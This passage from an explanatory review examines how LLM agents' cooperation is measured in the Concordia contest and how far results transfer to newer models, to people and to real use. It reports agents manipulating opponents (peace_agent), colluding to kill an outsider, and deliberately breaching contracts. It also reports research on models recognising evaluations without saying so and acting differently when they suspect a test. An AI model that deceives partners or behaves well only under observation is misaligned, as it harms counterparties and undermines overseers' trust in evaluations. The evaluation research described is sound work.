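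Smith and colleagues showed ability profiles only for agents whose scores the model could predict reasonably well on unseen data. For some agents, every predictive model they tried did worse than guessing the agent's average score. They also added the substrates and the two modes as further explanations. But they kept only the tags that went with lower scores, so the profiles aren't independent evidence that the tags made scenarios harder.

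Under the same method, the highest-scoring Melting Pot entries had the highest base chances, so they did especially well where the scenario required no cooperative skill. Some lower-scoring entries had better estimated abilities in reciprocity, convention following and behaving well towards newcomers. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra reward. They add that some ability estimates are uncertain because several tags applied to very few scenarios. The finding may not carry over to Concordia, because the Melting Pot agents had no language and either learned from pixels and rewards or followed hand-written rules. It does show that less cooperative agents can still score highest on carefully chosen cooperative scenarios.

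### What the judges saw

A language model also rated the Concordia agents from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency, and gave a short reason for each rating. Another check compared the strategy in an agent's code with the agent's actions recorded in the logs.

Agents with better trait ratings tended to earn higher returns. This is the most direct evidence that the scores track cooperation, because the ratings concern conduct rather than money. However, Smith and colleagues don't say how strong the relationship was or mention checking the ratings against those of human readers. The judge also read logs that could reveal how the episode turned out. A judge may well call a seller fair after seeing that both merchants were satisfied, and may call the same seller stubborn after seeing the talks fail. A better test would show the judge each log only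 up to the final decision, so that the outcome could not influence the rating.

Ratings for fairness, empathy and consistency were often low. Smith and colleagues often attribute the lapses in the logs, such as distraction and selfish decisions, to the underlying model, which sometimes failed to produce meaningful output at all. An agent that forgets to come to the strike earns the same as one that stays away on purpose, so a score lowered by such failures reflects the agent's competence as much as its willingness to cooperate.

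### What the teams were trying to win

The organisers told the teams what kind of agent they wanted, and many tried to build one. One team added an empathy module and gave weight to others' benefits. Another combined a reputation system with the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources.

By contrast, the entry peace_agent was built to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by echoing and altering what they had said. Its team calls the contest a "zero-sum competitive environment", one in which any player's gain must come from someone else. That description is wrong about the scenarios, which offered many chances for mutual gain, but it is understandable given the ranking, where one team can rise only if another falls. The final tables contain no entry under the name peace_agent, so it's unclear whether the manipulation worked. If it did, the final score would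 not have shown that the gains came from manipulation.

The 20 teams that answered the organisers' survey reported that Elo ratings and other measures sometimes didn't match their intuitive sense of cooperation. They also found the public ranking volatile, and several teams aimed for steady results rather than the top places. The evaluation model changed mid-contest, which made earlier scores hard to compare with later ones.

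The survey also suggests that engineering skill had a lot to do with success. Teams that rated themselves highly at working with open-source code finished much higher (a correlation of −0.95 with final rank, where 1 is the best rank). The correlation was −0.81 for programming and +0.20 for game theory, so teams that rated themselves higher at game theory tended to finish slightly worse. Correlations from at most 20 self-ratings are shaky, and −0.95 is surprisingly strong for any self-rating. Still, good engineering would be expected to help, because a buggy scaffold can make even an agent designed to cooperate perform badly.

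Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that teams had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. If so, the low evaluation scores are weaker evidence of how well language models can cooperate in general. Part of the drop may instead come from picking the luckiest of many attempts. The 878 attempts average about 35 per finishing team. Suppose a team tries 35 equally good versions, each with a true score of 0.42, and luck moves each development score up or down by about 0.03. The best of the 35 will score around 0.48 on average in development, then about 0.42 in the evaluation. The uncooperative groups that the organisers added for the evaluation would have lowered some scores further.

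Overfitting had been worse in Melting Pot. The winning team wrote separate rules for each of the four game worlds, and the top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues also found that teams whose own agents earned a lot often left the background players badly off. In one recording, two copies of the same agent worked together to kill the only outsider, then shared the territory. This play scores very well under equation 15, which doesn't count the outsider's losses.

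The Concordia contest guarded against some of this. Teams couldn't write rules for unseen scenarios as easily as for four known game worlds, and the final tested agents against each other's strategies. But the results cover only the focal agents. According to the paper's overview of the framework, the game master also computed the co-players' scores, so the organisers could have checked whether the leading agents left their partners better or worse off.

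The evidence suggests that the contest scores measure how well an agent did for itself in scenarios where cooperating usually helped. A very low score suggests that an agent couldn't cooperate even when doing so would have helped it, and the trait ratings support this. A high score is much weaker evidence that an agent is cooperative, because a persuasive free rider or an agent with a well-debugged scaffold could also have got one.

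### Measures to add

Trivedi and colleagues recommended using several measures of social welfare, as well as tracking how the background players fare. At the mill, a tester can get both from the balances that the code already keeps:

| What happens | Group total | Smallest balance | Gap between richest and poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody strikes | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Two strike | 46 | 8 | 2 |
| Three strike | 84 | 16 | 2 |
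| All five strike | 80 | 16 | 0 |

The total is highest when exactly three strike, because further strikers lose a day's pay for nothing. A tester who cares about equality would prefer all five to strike, which costs the group 4 coins but leaves nobody ahead. The earnings gap alone would be a poor measure, since it is also zero when nobody strikes and everyone is poor. In haggling, the price only divides a fixed gain between buyer and seller, so a tester has to measure equality instead of the total.

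Group measures have their own drawback, because they give everyone in the group the same credit. Mara and Tobias both belong to a group with 84 coins. To compare their contributions, a tester can ask what would have happened if one of them had chosen differently. If Mara had worked, the strike would have failed and the total would have fallen from 84 to 46. If Tobias had struck as well, the total would have fallen only to 82. The success of the strike therefore depended on Mara and not on Tobias, even though he has more money.

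This comparison becomes misleading when a fourth worker joins the strike. No single striker is then necessary, and the total would rise by 2 coins if any one of them went back to work, so each appears to have done harm. The *Shapley value*, which Tešić and colleagues describe as a standard tool for dividing credit in a team, avoids this by averaging each striker's effect over every possible order in which they could join. With four strikers, the group gains 32 coins over no strike, and each striker gets credit for 8. With three, the gain is 34 and each gets about 11.3. Tobias gets no credit while he keeps working. The number of possible teams grows very quickly with the size of the group, so the exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation. In Concordia it would also mean rerunning conversations that come out differently each time. The calculation is quite feasible with five players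 and a coded payoff.

None of these measures shows whether agents kept their word. Suppose Tobias told everyone from the start that he couldn't afford to lose a day's pay, while his friend promised to strike and then went to work. Both end with 18 coins and get zero credit for the strike. To tell them apart, a tester needs a list of who promised what, to whom and by when, to compare with the decisions in the log. The decisions are easy to record, but a person or a model judge has to identify the promises. Because an agent that never makes a promise can't break one, the tester should also report how many promises each agent made.

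Keeping promises isn't always good for everyone, either. Two fruit sellers who agree to charge 5 coins and stick to it have cooperated at their customers' expense, much like the two agents that killed the outsider in Melting Pot. A tester should therefore count the customers when adding up the group's welfare.

Different measures also catch different agents. Suppose a sixth entry to the mill promises to strike, persuades three colleagues to join, and then goes to work in place of Tobias's friend. It ends with 18 coins, the top score. The group total is 84, the highest possible, and the smallest balance is a respectable 16. If the tester reruns the week with a silent worker in its place and the strike never happens, the agent gets credit for the whole gain of 34 coins. Only the record of promises shows that it broke its word, which is probably what its colleagues would complain about first.

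## Do results carry over to other models, to people and to real use?

Suppose an entry at the mill promises to strike but goes to work in 30 of 40 runs. That result describes one scaffold running on one model in one invented mill. A reader would need separate evidence for each of three broader conclusions: that the scaffold would also break its word on a newer model, that human workers would do the same, or that the agent would cheat if it handled real money. An AI shopping assistant could keep every promise without behaving like a human shopper, and a simulation could predict human strikes well even if its agents were too unreliable to trust with a bank account.

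### From one model or scaffold to another

Smith and colleagues ran every contest entry on Gemma 2, which they chose over models such as Llama and Mistral for its performance at the price. Using a single model limits what the ranking means. An agent's average score depends on its scaffold, its model and how well the two fit together:

$$s_{fm} = \mu + \alpha_f + \beta_m + \gamma_{fm} \qquad (18)$$

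Here *s* is the score of scaffold *f* on model *m*, and *μ* is the average over all combinations. The term *α* is what the scaffold adds on average across models, *β* is what the model adds on average across scaffolds, and *γ* is the extra gain or loss from this pairing. If only one model is tested, the ranking of scaffolds reflects the sum of *α* and *γ*, and no analysis of the scores can separate them.

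Suppose a scaffold repeats the agent's goal before each decision. Gemma 2 sometimes lost track of its goals, so the reminder might raise its score from 0.40 to 0.50. A newer model without this problem might score 0.70 with or without the reminder, so a scaffold that did well in 2024 would no longer have an advantage.

Newer models should also produce less of the meaningless output that Smith and colleagues report, but fewer lapses don't guarantee more cooperation.

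Preprint searches found no rerun of the contest's scenarios on newer models, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest match, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), uses a different scenario to test Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on a shared Concordia scaffold. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in free text, then carry it out over 11 simulated weeks of payments and deliveries. They can't talk after they agree, and no court enforces the contract.

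The researchers gave the models 180 prepared contracts so that they could study how models carry out a contract separately from how they negotiate one. In the results below, each model's partner was a program that keeps its side of the contract until the other side breaks it. The last row shows how the same program did in the model's place.

| Agent | As customer, turns that kept the contract | As supplier, turns that kept the contract | As supplier, games with a breach |
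|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.4% | 85.1% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.9% | 95.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.1% | 88.4% | 28.9% |
| Program | 100% | 99.4% | 2.8% |

Claude was the most faithful of the three models as a customer and the least faithful as a supplier, so the ranking depends on the role even when the scaffold and the contracts are held fixed. The measured rate of compliance also depends on whether one counts turns or games. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the contract in 83% of its turns as a customer but broke it in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the goods.

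Gemma 2 often failed in the contest because it got confused, but these models often seem to have broken the contract on purpose. In a preliminary analysis that relied partly on a language model to read the agents' reasoning, 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches were deliberate. However, the models had been told to maximise their own gain. Breaches became much rarer when the researchers told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the partner again. Changing the story made less difference, since versions about hotel cleaning and AI hosting with the same underlying structure produced the same general pattern.

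Different models may cooperate in different ways. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that conversation reduced conflict in a game where agents could attack each other. GPT-5 kept the peace by proposing rules, GPT-5 Mini by repeating mutual pledges, Sonnet by talking about trust and partnership, and Gemini mostly by pointing to shared gains. A background player that responds only to explicit pledges would therefore give GPT-5 Mini an advantage, even if all four models were equally willing to cooperate.

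A change of scaffold can matter just as much when the model stays the same. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Concordia agents running on Gemma 2 took part in a version of a 1975 experiment in which the experimenter tells a participant to eat a dead earthworm, makes them wait ten minutes, then offers them the option of measuring the worm instead. None of the 50 agents with a minimal scaffold ate the worm. With three scaffolds based on different psychological theories, 60%, 78% and 86% of agents ate it. A tester who used only one scaffold might have reported its result as a fact about Gemma 2.

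A tester could find out what carries over by running ten scaffolds on each of four models, in scenarios no developer has seen. The game master and the background players should stay on one fixed model, so that they can't cause a change in score. If the scaffolds finish in nearly the same order on all four models, *α* matters more than *γ* and the ranking has some lasting value. If the order changes, developers will have to retest an agent whenever they replace its model.

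### From simulated agents to people

A social scientist who finds that talking makes simulated strikes more likely usually wants to know whether it does so among people. Vezhnevets and colleagues treat such a finding as a prediction about people, and in 2023 they proposed judging it by a ladder of evidence like the one used in medicine. In the market example, the rungs from weakest to strongest would be:

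1. *Agreement with theory.* When Tobias raises the price of lanterns, simulated customers buy fewer, as economics textbooks predict.
2. *Observational data.* The simulated sales resemble the records of real stalls.
3. *Controlled experiments.* People who play customers in a laboratory react to the higher price much as the agents do.
4. *Evidence from real life.* Real stallholders raise their prices, and sales fall as the simulation predicted.

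Predictions should also be tested on data that could not have influenced the model or the design of the simulation, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call the gold standard. A published experiment does not qualify if the model's training data described it, or if the builder adjusted the scene until its results matched the experiment's.

They also recommend checks such as varying the wording of a scene and comparing one simulation with another, but they say these can't replace a test on new data. A good match for one research question doesn't carry over to the next, so agents that answer questions about voting like real voters may still haggle differently from real shoppers.

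How strong the evidence must be depends on how it will be used. A researcher who is only choosing which pilot study to run can accept weaker evidence than a government that wants to change a policy. Vezhnevets and colleagues also accept somewhat weaker evidence about people who are hard to study. For example, people with little trust in others often refuse to talk to pollsters, but many of them write online, so a model may have learned something about them that surveys miss.

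#### Matching famous experiments

The worm experiment shows how hard it is to establish that results carry over. In the original study, 80% of people who had expected to eat the worm chose to eat it when they could have measured it instead. Agents with two of the three theory-based scaffolds gave similar results. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* also reproduces a 1959 study in which people turned pegs for half an hour and then agreed, for a small or a large payment, to tell the next participant that it had been fun. People who got the small payment later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got the large one, and so did the agents with theory-based scaffolds.

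The agents didn't behave this way at first. Many treated the peg-turning as meditation or a test of concentration, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. Some worried about animal ethics instead of being disgusted by the worm. In a third experiment, agents rating consumer products were suspicious of the manufacturers until the researchers gave the agents a memory of having no ethical concerns about the study.

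The researchers see these adjustments as useful discoveries about unstated assumptions in the original experiments. That seems reasonable, since a participant in the 1950s was less likely to think of a dull task as mindfulness. But a match after so much tuning to a known result is weak evidence about what people would do in a new experiment. The scaffolds also contain much of the theory they illustrate. One prompts the agent to find and resolve conflicts among its beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, which is close to what people do according to its theory. Scaffolds for all three rival theories reproduced the main results, so we can't use the simulations to determine which theory is right about people.

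#### One economy, two kinds of agent

Dizaji compared a Concordia simulation with a reinforcement-learning version rather than with people. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward. Both versions had six agents, three skilled builders and three novices. The agents could build houses from wood, stone and iron, trade finished houses, or trade building skill. They also paid taxes, which went towards producing more of these materials.

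Both versions used the same three systems of government. Under the libertarian system, each agent decided how to invest its own taxes. Under the utilitarian system, a central planner decided for everyone. Under the intermediate system, the planner followed the agents' votes. In Concordia, the game master acted as the planner and set taxes to promote either equality or productivity.

| Version | System that encouraged building most | What Dizaji compared |
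|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Voting | Houses built relative to trades |
| Concordia, aiming for equality | Utilitarian, by a small margin | Amount of building and trading |
| Concordia, aiming for productivity | Libertarian | Amount of building and trading |

Dizaji concludes that both kinds of agent understood the rules well enough to make some plans, although one Concordia run contained a hallucination. The two kinds produced different results about which government encourages building, and part of the difference may come from how building was measured. For example, a town that builds 10 houses and trades 5 has a higher ratio of building to trading than one that builds 20 and trades 20, but it builds half as many houses.

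Dizaji acknowledges running each setting only once, so chance could explain the rest. The learning agents may also have needed more training. Even perfect agreement between the two versions would have been little evidence about people, because neither used human data and both could have been wrong in the same way.

#### How far to trust simulated people

A more basic problem is that the members of a simulated group can be too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models tend to act as an "average persona". Of the 21 studies it reviews, most compared their simulations with real data, but fewer than half checked how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did check found less variation than among people.

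In the mill, for example, suppose each worker joins the strike once enough colleagues are already on strike, as in the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which Wu and colleagues cite. If the five workers need zero, one, two, three and four colleagues, the first walks out, the second follows, and soon all five are on strike. If they are replaced with five average workers who each need two colleagues, nobody goes first and there is no strike. The average threshold is 2 in both groups, but one group ends with 80 coins and the other with 50.

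More detailed biographies may not solve this, because agents with different pasts can still make the same decision. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how much agents' behaviour varies. Where it varies too little, they would limit claims to broad patterns in group behaviour. They accept that some questions need little variety. For instance, segregated neighbourhoods can emerge in a simulation even when its agents are quite similar.

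Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more hopeful. They agree that lack of diversity is a problem and name four others: bias in how models portray particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by non-human processes, and poor accuracy in unfamiliar situations. They argue that researchers can make progress on all five, and that most studies have used only a few of the available methods.

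Their best evidence comes from three projects. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, and its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error. Binz and colleagues trained a model on data from 160 experiments, and it outperformed existing models of human cognition. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. For example, if someone gives the same answer twice 80% of the time, an agent that gets 68% of that person's answers right would score 85%.

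These results mostly concern average effects or the answers of one person at a time. A model that predicts an average well can still produce five workers who all wait for someone else to strike first. Anthis and colleagues themselves describe a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

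The training that makes models helpful could also distort simulations of cooperation. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people, and they suggest asking a model to predict a person's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing that person. That might improve a forecast of a strike, but it would give up the role-play that Concordia agents depend on.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm, and Wu and colleagues also value them for generating hypotheses. They differ mainly on whether the lack of variety is a limit of current models or a problem that better methods can fix. For game-master scenes, the case for caution is currently stronger because the outcome depends on how different people react to one another.

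A direct test would have groups of people play the same scene. Sixty groups of five could play the mill workers through typed chat, with the same rules, information and time to talk as the agents, and with small real payments for the coins they earn. The researchers would publish the simulation's predictions first, then compare them with how often the groups' strikes succeed, how much the number of strikers varies between groups, and how both change when the workers can't talk. Because members of a group influence each other, the 300 people would provide only 60 independent results. If half the strikes succeed, the margin of error on the success rate is about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a large mismatch.

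### From a simulated scene to real money and tools

An agent that pays its debts in a simulated market might not pay them when it controls a real account, possibly because it recognises the simulation as a test. Most of the evidence on whether models recognise tests comes from ordinary benchmarks, with prompts such as exam questions and harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often agents recognise a game-master scene.

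*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) searched the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separates test prompts from real users' messages. At the best layer found in each model, the pattern scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had noticed a test. The test prompts and real messages also differed in style and subject, so a model might distinguish them without concluding anything about being tested.

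A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that Anthropic published. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only unprompted remarks would have thought that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

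Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning the test in words. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

| Prompts | Model not told about a test | Model told it is in a test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
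| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks for agents | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment, stories that tempt an agent to misbehave | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat, real users' messages | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The low rates for agent tasks don't show that the model was unaware of being tested, because the sign hardly ever appeared in those tasks even when the prompt announced a test. This matters for anyone building a simulated market, which resembles those tasks more than it resembles an exam. Before this training, the same model commented on the purpose of the evaluation in 13.5% of the Agentic Misalignment cases. Donnelly and colleagues also tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's internal activity, but none did so reliably. Testers can't yet simply filter out the runs in which an agent has noticed the test.

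Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, some experiments found that adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open models. In some studies, models that mentioned a test also behaved more safely. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

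A simple formula shows when recognition makes a test misleading:

$$\Delta = (w_T - w_U)(g_S - g_N) \qquad (19)$$

Here *Δ* is how far the test overstates good conduct. *w* is the share of cases in which the agent suspects a test, with the subscript *T* for test scenes and *U* for real use. *g* is how often the agent keeps its word, with the subscript *S* for cases where it suspects a test and *N* for cases where it doesn't. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 40% of simulated markets and 10% of real ones, and pays its debts 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 70% of the time when it doesn't. It will pay 80% of its debts in the test and 72.5% in real use, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect its conduct.

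Even without signs of a test, a simulation would differ from real use in other ways. Mara's agent plays a villager, whereas a deployed assistant spends a user's money and may have instructions from the company that runs it. Its partners can complain, sue or refuse to trade again. In the contract experiment, agents broke far fewer contracts when they expected to deal with the partner again, so a single simulated deal could make an agent look worse than it would be in a lasting business relationship. It could also make an agent look better, because an assistant with access to email and a bank account has ways to cheat that the builder of a scene may not have included.

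The contest and the contract experiment used only simulated payments, so neither can show how well agents' conduct with simulated money predicts their conduct with real money. Testing that would require following the same agents into real use. For example, a tester could score ten agents in simulated markets, then give each a small real budget, a spending limit and the same kind of purchases to make. The model, scaffold and instructions would have to stay fixed throughout. After a few months, the tester would compare how often each agent kept its promises in the simulation and in real trades. With only ten agents, the correlation between the two would have to reach about 0.63 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

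Real trades will also produce situations that the simulation didn't include, such as a late delivery or a refund sent twice by mistake. The tester can rebuild these as game-master scenes and run the same agent through them several times. If the agent returned the extra refund in the simulation but kept the real one, the tester could investigate why.
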